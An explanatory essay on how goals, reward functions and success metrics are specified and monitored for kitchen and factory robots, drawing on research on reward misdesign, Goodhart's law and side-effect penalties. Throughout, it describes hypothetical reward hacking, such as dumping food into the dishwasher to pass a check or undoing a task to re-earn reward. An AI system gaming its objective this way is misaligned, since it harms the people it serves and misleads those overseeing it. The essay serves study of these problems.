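# Setting goals and success metrics for household and industrial robots, and monitoring whether they are met

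## Objectives, metrics and monitors in robotics

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each movement. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly arms that repeat one programmed motion, such as welding a seam or stacking boxes on a pallet. In the last few years, developers have begun to control robots with trained neural networks instead, and these robots attempt jobs that nobody programmed step by step, such as folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making coffee. Engineers can learn most of what a programmed arm will do by reading its program, but they cannot read a trained network this way. So somebody has to state what the robot should achieve, choose measurements that stand in for that aim, and decide who reviews the measurements and acts on them.

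Two invented robots serve as examples here. The kitchen robot works in a family home and moves dishes from the table to the dishwasher after meals. The factory robot takes metal parts from a bin and places them one at a time in a drilling machine.

### Four things people call the goal

The kitchen robot's "goal" can mean four different things. The *objective* is what the people responsible want the robot to bring about and avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *success criterion* is the rule for deciding whether one run (one attempt at the task from start to finish) counts as a success. The *reward function* computes the numerical score that training is meant to raise. The *reported metric* is the figure that reaches a manager or a customer. It is usually a *proxy metric*, a quantity people measure in place of the objective because they cannot measure the objective directly.

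| | Kitchen robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Clean, unbroken dishes and a usable table; nobody hurt; no food thrown out that someone wanted | The machine always has an undamaged, properly seated part; nobody hurt |
| Success criterion | Table empty and dishwasher door shut within ten minutes | Sensor in the machine registers a part within 20 seconds |
| Reward function | One point for each item that leaves the table, minus a little for every second | One point when the sensor registers a part, minus a little for every second |
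| Reported metric | Tables cleared per hour | Parts loaded per shift |

A robot can meet the kitchen criterion, collect nearly the full reward and improve the hourly figure by dumping plates, glasses and a half-eaten sandwich into the dishwasher and shutting the door, but the family would be very unhappy with the result. In the factory, a slightly crooked part still trips the sensor, and the drill then ruins it. Parts per shift goes up, while the scrap is recorded in another department's accounts.

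These things come to differ partly because different people usually write them. The family or the plant holds the objective, a test engineer writes the criterion, a training team writes the reward function, and someone in sales or management picks the headline figure. A good reward function also doesn't have to resemble the objective. A developer may sensibly give points for moving the gripper towards a cup because this helps the robot learn to grasp, even though nobody wants reaching for its own sake. A reward function should be judged by how the robot behaves after training.

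### States to reach and quantities to raise

"The table is clear" describes a state of the world that is either true or false, and the task is finished once it is true, whereas "tables cleared per hour" is a quantity with no value that counts as finished.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. One is the goal predicate, a true-or-false check on the final state of a run, which the survey lists as a simulation-only method. A simulator holds the exact position of every cup, whereas in a real kitchen those positions have to be inferred from camera images.

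Both kinds of goal can go wrong. A check on the final state ignores how the robot got there, so a robot can pass it by putting a sandwich in the dishwasher, but it gives no credit for going beyond that state. With a quantity, every behaviour that raises the number counts as an improvement, including behaviours nobody thought of when choosing it: taking plates from people who are still eating, throwing cutlery instead of placing it, or putting a clean cup back on the table to clear it again. The family needs the table cleared perhaps three times a day, so a higher hourly rate hardly helps them. If the factory's drill needs 40 seconds per part, it can't take more than 90 parts an hour, however fast the robot loads them. A target of "at least 90 an hour, with no more than one crooked part" would turn the quantity back into a goal the robot can fully meet, with no credit for exceeding it.

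One common technique turns a rule into a quantity. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Software computes a margin that is positive when the robot keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. Closing at 0.05 metres scores higher than closing at 0.2 metres, though both satisfy the rule. The margin is useful for monitoring because it shows how close a run came to breaking the rule. Used as a training score, however, it would reward the robot for closing the gripper ever nearer the table, which the rule doesn't require.

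### How a robot learns a task

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what it senses into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which are networks that developers first train on images and text from the web and then train further to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(A | o), the probability that the network assigns to each possible short sequence of future actions A, given the robot's current input o. That input consists of camera images, an instruction such as "clear the table", and the positions of the robot's joints.

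Training generally starts with imitation. People steer a robot through the task by remote control, and the training software adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to what the person did in each situation. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data behind π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours. Adding a new task can take far less data. *RL Token* (2026) starts from a later model in the same series and adds between one and ten hours of demonstrations for a new task.

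Plain imitation does not score the outcome, so the objective comes only from what the demonstrators did. If they always loaded knives point down, the robot probably will too. It has no example to copy when a toddler reaches across the table unless a demonstration included that situation. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) states that imitation reproduces the behaviours in the demonstrations but does not enforce safety once the robot is in use.

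Reinforcement learning often follows. The robot attempts the task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. A team at Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a version that they ran on real robots:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. Each run gets a label for its outcome, and sometimes an expert takes over partway to correct a mistake (an *intervention*).
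2. The team trains a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. The scale runs from −1 to 0, and 0 means the task is complete.
3. For each action the software computes an *advantage*: the reward over the next few steps, plus the predicted value after them, minus the predicted value before them. A positive result means that things went better than expected.
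4. The team retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks whether an action was an improvement. Conditioning on "improvement" then yields a better policy than the one that collected the data.

By the company's own measurements, this more than doubled the number of completions in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. The company also reports that one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and another folded unfamiliar laundry for over two hours in a home that was new to it.

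The outcome label records only whether a run met the success criterion, but the value function counts steps, so training favours faster runs even though nobody labels them as fast. If the kitchen robot were trained the same way, a shortcut that saved ten seconds would count as progress as long as the run was still labelled "success". That could include a shortcut that damages the glasses, unless the person labelling the runs checks them.

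Once training ends, a deployed robot keeps the behavior it learned, and changing the reward function has no effect until the robot is trained again. Amin and colleagues' method, however, feeds runs from deployment back into training, so the reward function continues to shape the robot after it starts work.

### Where a metric gets its influence

Reward is only one of the ways a number can influence what a robot does. Wan and colleagues call any mechanism that scores robot behaviour a *verifier*, and they find verifiers at several stages of development.

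Developers use scores to select data before training begins. If the kitchen robot's makers discard the slowest fifth of their demonstrations, they may be removing clumsy ones or ones in which people handled wine glasses carefully. During reinforcement learning, the score directly shapes what the robot learns, as described above. While the robot is running, software can generate several candidate actions and use a score to choose among them, and a *runtime monitor* can raise an alarm or stop the robot when a reading crosses a threshold.

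Companies also use scores to decide which version of a policy to ship, and the choice of metric can reverse that decision. *RL Token* reports throughput, the number of successful completions per ten minutes, alongside success rate. One rival method in its comparison had a high success rate but fell well behind on throughput. For example, one version of the kitchen robot might need four minutes per table and succeed 95% of the time. Over an hour of continuous testing, it would clear about 14 tables and average fewer than one failure. Another version might need three minutes and succeed 80% of the time, clearing 16 tables with four failures. The second version has higher throughput, but a family that has to sweep up after each failure would presumably prefer the first.

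All of these scores are hard to obtain in the physical world. A mathematics program can check an answer exactly and with almost no effort. By contrast, Wan and colleagues point out that a robot's success has to be inferred from imperfect sensors, and that testing a policy takes time on physical machines. The robot's performance often has to be judged before the task ends, because a single wrong action can break something. A pass or fail score also leaves out how well or how safely the robot did the job.

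### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A metric is a reliable proxy for an objective only under the conditions in which someone has checked that the two go together. When people demonstrate table-clearing, fast work and happy families may well go together, because practised people are both quick and careful. But a robot trained for speed can learn ways of clearing a table that no person would use and that are quick but not careful. The correlation found in people may therefore not hold for the robot.

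Picking the robot with the highest score tends to overstate its value even when nothing exploits the metric. The measured score is M = V + E, where V is what the family actually values and E is everything else that affects the score (easy tables on test day, a generous labeller, luck). A company tests many versions and ships the one with the highest M, which probably has both a high V and a high E. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average only half of the winner's lead in M over the typical version comes from V. The problem gets worse when training can find behaviour that raises E but lowers V, because a higher score then means a worse robot. Researchers call this reward hacking.

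Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and its strength depends on how hard people try to raise a metric and how easily a robot can raise it without doing the job. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. This fits Goodhart's law, but a benchmark that was too narrow from the start would produce the same failures even if nobody had tried to optimize the score.

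### The factory and the home

A factory can make the gap between metric and objective fairly small. Its robot does one task all day, with the same parts and the same machine. Trained staff work around it, and a fence keeps them out of reach while it moves. Newer robots mostly start under such conditions too. A *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint describes Agility's humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts plant. The same report contrasts traditional industrial robots, which follow fixed rules to a constant result, with humanoids, which run on AI that operates on statistical likelihoods. A fence protects people from both kinds, however the robot behaves.

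Small error rates add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. A kitchen robot makes far fewer movements, but the same error rate can still spoil many of its tasks, because each task takes several movements. If clearing a table takes 30 movements and each goes right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the robot clears only about 74% of tables without a mistake.

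The home also lacks most of the conditions that make a factory manageable. The task changes from meal to meal and when guests visit. The people giving instructions have had no training, and some are children, who may climb on the robot or tell it to do something silly. The robot can't be fenced off because it has to work around people. Families differ on what counts as success, and so do members of the same family, since one may want to keep leftovers that another would throw away. Using cameras to check the results would also intrude on private rooms.

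### How many robots there are

In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics estimates that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. The estimate is based on data from nearly all industrial robot suppliers. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. Most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines for repetitive work, according to Rachman and colleagues, so the total is little guide to how many run on learned policies.

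For homes, the federation publishes sales figures, which do not show how many older robots are still in use. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, nearly seven times the total number of robots in factories. The figure comes from a sample of 238 service-robot suppliers, and the federation does not scale it up to the whole industry. The robots sold are mostly mass-market domestic models, a category that includes vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and nothing in the count suggests that robots able to clear a table are common.

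The same release reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use. According to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, which relays Reuters, research institutes and companies bought many of them to collect training data, and carmakers were running pilots with a few robots at a time, sometimes dozens. Forecasts for 2026 are far higher. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 shipments, and Bank of America expects about 90,000.

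### Who could keep watch

Six parties could check whether a robot meets its objective, and each sees different evidence. The *manufacturer* can compare runs across thousands of machines, if its robots send data back, and can usually change the policy. The *operator*, the business or household using the robot, sees what it delivers each day and can switch it off. The *user* is the person next to the robot, such as a machinist or a child at the table, and is often the first to notice that something has gone wrong. A *certifier* examines a design against a standard, typically before sale, so it sees test results but little of daily use. An *insurer* learns of failures that lead to claims. A *regulator* learns of reported accidents and may have the power to demand records or order a recall. The law where the robot is sold determines which of these parties are required to check.

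In a factory, the robot's manufacturer, operator and user are mostly separate organisations, with staff whose job includes checking. The plant can count its own scrap and compare the count with the manufacturer's figures. In a home, the family is both operator and user. It knows which glasses broke but probably keeps no record. Any detailed record the manufacturer holds is likely to include video of the family's kitchen.

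## Writing down what the robot should achieve and avoid

No one monitoring a robot can tell whether it is doing well until somebody has written down what "well" means. It is best to start from the robot's purpose and then decide how its sensors can check whether that purpose is met. People who start from the sensors tend to end up with a criterion such as "table empty, dishwasher door shut", which is easy to test but leaves out most of the purpose.

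### A specification for the kitchen robot

The robot's purpose is to let the family get up after a meal and not think about the dishes again. Besides the parents who bought it, the robot affects a toddler who grabs things, a grandfather who eats slowly, guests who have never seen it work, and neighbours who hear crockery through the wall at night. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar list of what matters for self-driving cars, which includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. It adds that the weight each group's interests deserve can change with the region, even for the same car.

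After listing the people, the writer can sort what those people want into a test of the final state, limits that hold at every moment, and preferences that the robot may trade off against each other.

| | Clause | What the robot has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Every dish from the table is in the dishwasher rack, and none is chipped or broken | Which objects are dishes; small cracks |
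| | Leftovers are in the fridge, unless someone said to throw them away | Food worth keeping, as opposed to scraps |
| | The table is empty except for things the family keeps there, such as a vase | Which things those are |
| Limits | A gripper holding a knife stays at least 50 cm from any person | Distance to the nearest hand or face |
| | The robot takes nothing from a person who is still eating | Whether someone has finished |
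| | The arm stops within half a second when anyone says "stop" | Speech over the noise of a family meal |
| Preferences | Avoiding breakages matters more than speed | Breakages and minutes |
| | After nine in the evening, quiet matters more than speed | Noise level and the time |

These numbers are invented, but a real specification needs numbers like them and someone who can justify them. The clauses can also conflict. Suppose the toddler shouts "stop" while the arm is holding a stack of plates above her head. Freezing satisfies the clause but leaves the plates above her. The writer might instead define stopping as lowering the load onto the nearest clear surface, but half a second is too short for that.

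The specification should also define an acceptable way for the robot to fail. For example, if the robot can't clear the table within the limits, it should leave the table alone and tell the family. Without that clause, all unfinished runs count as equally bad, whether the robot sensibly refused the task or smashed a plate.

### Predicates, temporal logic and rewards

The writer can join the final-state clauses into a single goal predicate, such as: dishes in the rack, and none broken, and leftovers in the fridge. Predicates suit jobs with a definite end, and they can also supply the reward for training. In their survey, Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, a method whose only reward is a simulator's success check. Starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task, it reached near-perfect performance. For long jobs, some benchmarks split the predicate into stages so that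 a robot earns credit for the part it completed. The survey also points out that each predicate is written once and then determines every result on the benchmark, yet benchmark reports seldom include how often the check is wrong.

*Temporal logic* is a family of formal languages for requirements that involve "always", "before" or "until", which a predicate on the final state can't express. Software can check a recorded run against these requirements. With Signal Temporal Logic, the version most common in robotics, the check produces the margin described earlier.

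Suppose the robot measures its distance to the nearest person four times while carrying a knife and gets 0.90, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.80 metres. The margin for the knife clause, "always at least 0.50 metres", is the smallest surplus, 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 metres, so the robot narrowly kept the rule. If the third reading had been 0.45, the margin would have been −0.05 metres and the run a violation, even though the average distance would have been 0.69 metres. For "at some point within ten minutes", the margin is the largest surplus in that period. For two clauses joined by "and", it is the smaller of the two margins. If the other clause concerns noise, the software has to compare 0.05 metres with, say, 3 decibels, so whoever chooses how to scale the two units influences which clause sets the combined margin.

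Temporal logic works well for stating limits and rules about order, such as "put the food away before loading the plate", but it still depends on good measurements. SafeManip, a system in Wan and colleagues' survey, reports when each violation began and how long it lasted. However, it reads exact positions from a simulator, and its developers left the use of real cameras to future work.

A reward function specifies how much delay is worth accepting to save a glass, which neither of the previous two forms does. Its scores for the steps of a run add up to the run's *return*, and training adjusts the robot's behavior to raise the average return over many runs. Because training uses an average, the function ranks gambles as well as outcomes. For example, it implicitly determines whether a quick method that sometimes breaks a glass is better than a slow one that never does. Preferences belong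 in the reward function, and most of the difficulties arise in writing it.

### Why weights are hard to set

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives a small example with a car. Reaching the destination earns 10, standing idle earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Everyone would agree with that order. Now consider a way of driving that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is

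0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4.

That driving scores 4 and leaving the car parked scores 0, so training on these numbers favours the driving, even though hardly anyone would be willing to ride in such a car.

To reverse the preference, the crash penalty must exceed 90, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. In general, with success worth 10 and idling worth 0, the break-even penalty for a crash probability *p* is 10(1 − *p*)/*p*. If people will accept at most one crash in 100 trips, the penalty must be 990, and for one in 1,000 it must be 9,990. With the original −50, driving scores better than idling whenever it crashes on fewer than one trip in six, which few people would guess from the three numbers.

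Knox and his co-authors used this calculation to test published reward functions. They collected 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined 10 of them exhaustively, mostly by writing to the researchers. For each function, they compared three drives: one that arrives, one in which the car stays parked, and one that goes well until the car crashes halfway. They solved for the crash probability at which driving and staying parked score the same, the *indifference point*, and converted it into kilometres per collision. Readers can compare that figure with estimates for human drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

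Most of the functions failed a check that came before the conversion. Knox reports that seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash above staying parked. This can happen when a function rewards progress. A car that gets +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for then crashing ends with +3, while a parked car gets 0. One of the two functions that passed this check gives 1 point for getting across an intersection and −10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty per step, the total score is zero when the car crashes in one of every 11 attempts to cross.

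The same test takes a few minutes for the kitchen robot. Its first reward function gave one point for each item that left the table and subtracted a little for every second. A glass that falls on the floor counts as having left the table, so sweeping twelve items off the edge earns about 12 points, while leaving the table untouched earns at most 0. Every member of the family would rank those two outcomes the other way round.

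If breaking something carries a penalty of a million points, the robot's best plan may be never to move, because every movement carries some risk. Some training software also cuts large values down to a fixed range before learning from them, so −1,000,000 might count as −1. Penalties for time can cause a different problem. If the robot loses points every second and dropping the tray ends the run, a robot that is doing badly can get a better score by dropping the tray early.

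Another source of error is *shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward function penalised the car for changing lanes, which would discourage it from moving away from a pedestrian who was acting unpredictably. Even the points for moving a gripper towards a cup, mentioned earlier, could lead the robot to move back and forth to collect them repeatedly. It is safer to also subtract points for every retreat, so that a round trip adds nothing to the score. Knox advises writing the true reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function, so that developers can see when the shaped score rises and the true one doesn't. Of the papers examined exhaustively, eight used shaping, and none of them described such a separation.

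### How well people write rewards and goals

In practice, hardly anyone derives the weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means training a policy, watching it, adjusting the numbers and training again. The paper's experiments suggest that this process finds only what works with one particular training setup.

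One study used a simulated game in which a creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true measure of success is how many of 200 steps it spends not hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team trained the creature with 5,196 such functions and ranked them by the true measure. Then they changed one training setting, the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So a reward function that did well under the old setting was hardly more likely than any other to do well under the new one.

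The team then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best creature they could. Most were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Twenty-five submitted a reward function whose highest-scoring behaviour was correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 submitted one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. Twenty-two people had tried several functions and submitted one that was correct at least when the corners were neighbouring. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard training algorithms. All but one person used shaping, though the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone.

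The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. With these numbers, a creature gets the highest total reward by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it collects 0.3 at every step and avoids the risky walk to the food. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

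Booth and colleagues studied a single game, and a company with months to spare would presumably catch an error like that one. But the company would not have the true measure of success, which the experimenters could use to find the errors.

In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), people without AI expertise specified rewards correctly more often than goals. Fifteen participants watched videos of simulated robots carrying a suitcase, stacking blocks or driving a passenger. They then tried to specify the behaviour they had seen, once as a goal, by choosing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by filling in a table of scores. They got 18% of the goals right and 47% of the rewards.

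Part of the gap arose because a reward counted as correct even if it allowed other behaviours that scored equally well, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Excluding those rewards still leaves 38% correct. The most common error in the goals was including intermediate steps. For example, people wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although the video ended with the suitcase on the floor, and no final state can satisfy both. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a third version, 15 people scored facts alone instead of pairs of facts and actions, and both figures were 67%.

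In the study, writing rewards took about 1.8 times as long as writing goals and felt like more work, and 87% of participants found goals easier. But the study doesn't support the idea that goals are easier to get right, at least in small tasks. Another 15 people picked which of three videos a given specification would produce, and they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Choosing among three videos is simpler than writing a specification, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the writing results. Still, they suggest that a robot's settings screen should show the family a simulated result before they confirm anything.

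Rani and colleagues also found that people included unnecessary facts more often than they left out necessary ones. Their tasks had only six or seven facts each, few enough for anyone to check one by one. A kitchen has far too many to check that way, and omissions are likely to do more damage there.

### Side effects and penalties for change

A *side effect* is a change the robot makes to its surroundings that the objective did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else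 in the room. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings gives no weight to the rest, so training will favor a tiny gain in the task even when it causes a large amount of damage.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that listing such constraints explicitly is labour-intensive and brittle. Risky shortcuts are common enough in housework that *OopsieVerse* (2026) builds a benchmark around them. Most of its 32 simulated tasks have an easy method that risks damage and a more careful one that avoids it.

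Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on change itself. At each step the robot receives

reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state),

where the baseline is the state the robot's surroundings "should" be in, *d* measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight. The penalty has to allow intended changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

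Their measure, *relative reachability*, calculates how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages the losses to give a penalty. If a kitchen consists of three glasses, each of which can be on the table, in the dishwasher or broken, it has 27 possible states. The simplest version of the measure counts each state as either reachable or not. Moving glasses to the dishwasher carries no penalty, since the robot can put them back. Breaking one glass leaves 9 reachable states, so the penalty is 18/27, or 0.67. Breaking all three leaves one, so the penalty is 26/27, or 0.96. An older measure checks only whether the baseline state itself is still reachable, so its penalty is 1 whether the robot breaks one glass or three. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking three, but once a robot has broken one glass, breaking the other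 two adds only 0.30.

*Attainable utility preservation*, a method from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. It computes how well the robot could achieve each goal from the current state and from the baseline, then penalises the robot for the average difference, whether its ability has increased or decreased. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals led to cautious and effective behaviour in simple grid environments. This is presumably because a change such as a broken vase gets in the way of many goals, whatever they are.

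Most of the trouble comes from the baseline. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot is also penalized for changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a customer. With this baseline and either of the two newer measures, the program took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, because that can't be undone. The kitchen robot might keep the last slice of cake away from a child for the same reason.

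Using "what would have happened if the robot had done nothing" as the baseline avoids this problem but creates another. In a second test, the program earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing. Similarly, a kitchen robot could clear the table, collect its reward and then put the dirty plates back.

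To fix this, the team compared the effects of each action, including later ones, with those of doing nothing for that one step. With this baseline, both newer measures behaved well in all three small environments where they were tested. However, the team chose β separately for each penalty and environment by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance. A designer can't do that without already having a way to measure the true objective. The method also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than these grids.

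*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the remaining problems. The single-step baseline removes the robot's reason to put the vase back, but also its reason to clean up after itself. If the robot opens the fridge to put leftovers away, it is penalized immediately for all the food that would spoil if the door stayed open, and it gets no credit for closing the door. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, for example when a car is on a motorway or a robot arm is partway through lifting something. When small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, almost everything the robot does counts as a big change, so it either freezes or acts under a penalty that is too weak.

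I would expect a family to object first that change is not the same as harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. Changing how heavily the penalty counts doesn't help, because the penalty doesn't distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste. Someone would have to write down what people value to make that distinction, and impact penalties were supposed to spare designers most of that work.

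The weight, β, is also hard to choose. Designers often start with a high β, at which the robot does nothing, and lower it until the robot starts working. As Lindner and colleagues note, the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the robot from inaction to harmful behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is better than guessing, but the guarantee doesn't rule out individual accidents, and somebody still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

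### Hard limits or weighted penalties

If the robot's objective treats harm as a weighted penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh it. For example, if a scratch on a child's arm subtracts 100 points, clearing enough tables makes up for it. A hard limit rules out the action whatever the gain. That seems right for knives near people but wrong as a general rule about change, because "never do anything irreversible" would stop the kitchen robot from scraping a plate into the bin.

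Lindner and colleagues point out that, for a given constraint, there can be a penalty weight at which the best behaviour under the penalty is also the best behaviour within the constraint. A developer can therefore state the limit, for example "no more than one broken glass in 1,000 meals", and use the training software to search for the weight. Families can probably say how many breakages they would tolerate more easily than how many points to deduct for a broken glass.

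A limit on a robot's behavior depends on how it is enforced, and telling the robot what to avoid is a weak way to enforce it. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on a real arm in five household scenarios, with 50 trials for each instruction. The robot succeeded in 91.6% of trials when the instruction said what to do, but in only 12.4% when it said what to leave out. On a storage task, it respected the exclusion in one of 50 trials. After extra training on negated instructions, it did so in all 50, and its successes on a negated sorting instruction rose from 9 to 40. Its successes on the ordinary sorting instruction fell from 46 to 42.

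Even a plain word such as "avoid" must be defined before software can enforce it. For "avoid the wine bottle", *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a model to label short video clips as safe or unsafe. A clip is unsafe if, in any frame, the bottle has been touched, moved, tilted, toppled, spilled or broken, or another object has been pushed into it.

Engineers can instead put the limit outside the policy, in a software layer that checks each proposed movement and overrides it if necessary. Wan and colleagues describe one such layer, which lets an arm move only if it could come to a complete stop before a person could reach it. In simulation with recorded human movements, the policy also learned better with the layer, because serious collisions no longer cut practice runs short. Mathematical proofs exist for some such layers, but they hold only as far as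 the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate.

Training a policy to respect the limits can reduce its performance. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) trained a model to avoid actions that could injure people. Unsafe actions fell substantially, but average success on one set of ordinary tasks dropped from 73.7% to 64.1%, with smaller drops on the other tests.

Wide no-go zones around everything fragile would soon cover the worktop in a small kitchen, leaving the robot little room to work. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) calls such zones naive and proposes estimating what each part of the robot could hit if something failed, weighted by how severe the contact would be. With this approach, an arm could pass over a wooden spoon but would take a longer route around a pan of hot oil.

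For the kitchen robot, the knife distance and the stop command should be hard limits, enforced by software that the policy can't override and the family can't switch off. For breakages, a budget per thousand meals works better. Noise and speed can be weighted terms in the reward, because a wrong weight causes the family some irritation and can be corrected the following week.

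## Learning the objective from the people it serves

The kitchen robot's specification has eight clauses, and none covers the tablets beside the grandfather's plate. A longer list would cover them but miss something else. The designer can instead leave part of the objective open and have software estimate it from evidence, including how the family clears a table, the reward function the designer wrote and the kitchen it was written for, the state of the room before the robot starts, and people's answers to the robot's questions.

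### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual training by starting from recorded behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose the mother carries plates six at a time but wine glasses one by one. A reward function that favours speed and penalizes broken glass would explain the extra trips, but one that favours speed alone would not.

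A record of a person's behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, because many functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour. People also make mistakes, so most methods assume only that a person picks better options more often. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). With β = 1, a person choosing between options with rewards of 9 and 7 takes the better one about 88% of the time. The choice is random when β = 0, and the chance of a mistake approaches zero as β grows.

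The robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward it has inferred as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that infers from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee. A robot that adopted this reward would try to get coffee for itself, so the paper instead makes the robot's objective to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

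### The written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function is also human behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. In their example, Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. She penalises grass but leaves out lava because there was none where she tested the robot, so the omission doesn't show whether she minds lava.

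The inference uses Bayes' rule. Let *r* be the reward function that she wrote, *M* the environment she wrote it for, and *w* a candidate for what she really wants:

P(*w* | *r*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β·*V*(*w*, *r*)) / *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the candidate's prior probability. *V*(*w*, *r*) is the average score that objective *w* gives to the behaviour that *r* produces in *M*. β measures how good she is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β·*V*(*w*, *r*′)) over every reward function *r*′ she could have written.

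The kitchen robot has two candidate objectives. Objective A gives 10 points for a cleared table, minus a small penalty for time. Objective B is the same but also subtracts 3 points for a broken glass. Each starts with a probability of one half, and β is 1. The designer could have written down either objective and wrote A.

If her test kitchen had only plastic cups, the robot would clear up in the same fast way under A and B, earning 10 points under both objectives. She would be as likely to write A if she wanted B as if she wanted A, so the probability of each stays at one half. If the test kitchen had glasses, writing A would make the robot rush and break one, while writing B would make it work carefully and lose a point for time.

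| | Score for rushing | Score for careful work | Chance that she writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 10 | 9 | 0.73 |
| She wants B | 7 | 9 | 0.12 |

The probability that she wants A is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. She saw glasses break and still left them out, which suggests she doesn't much mind.

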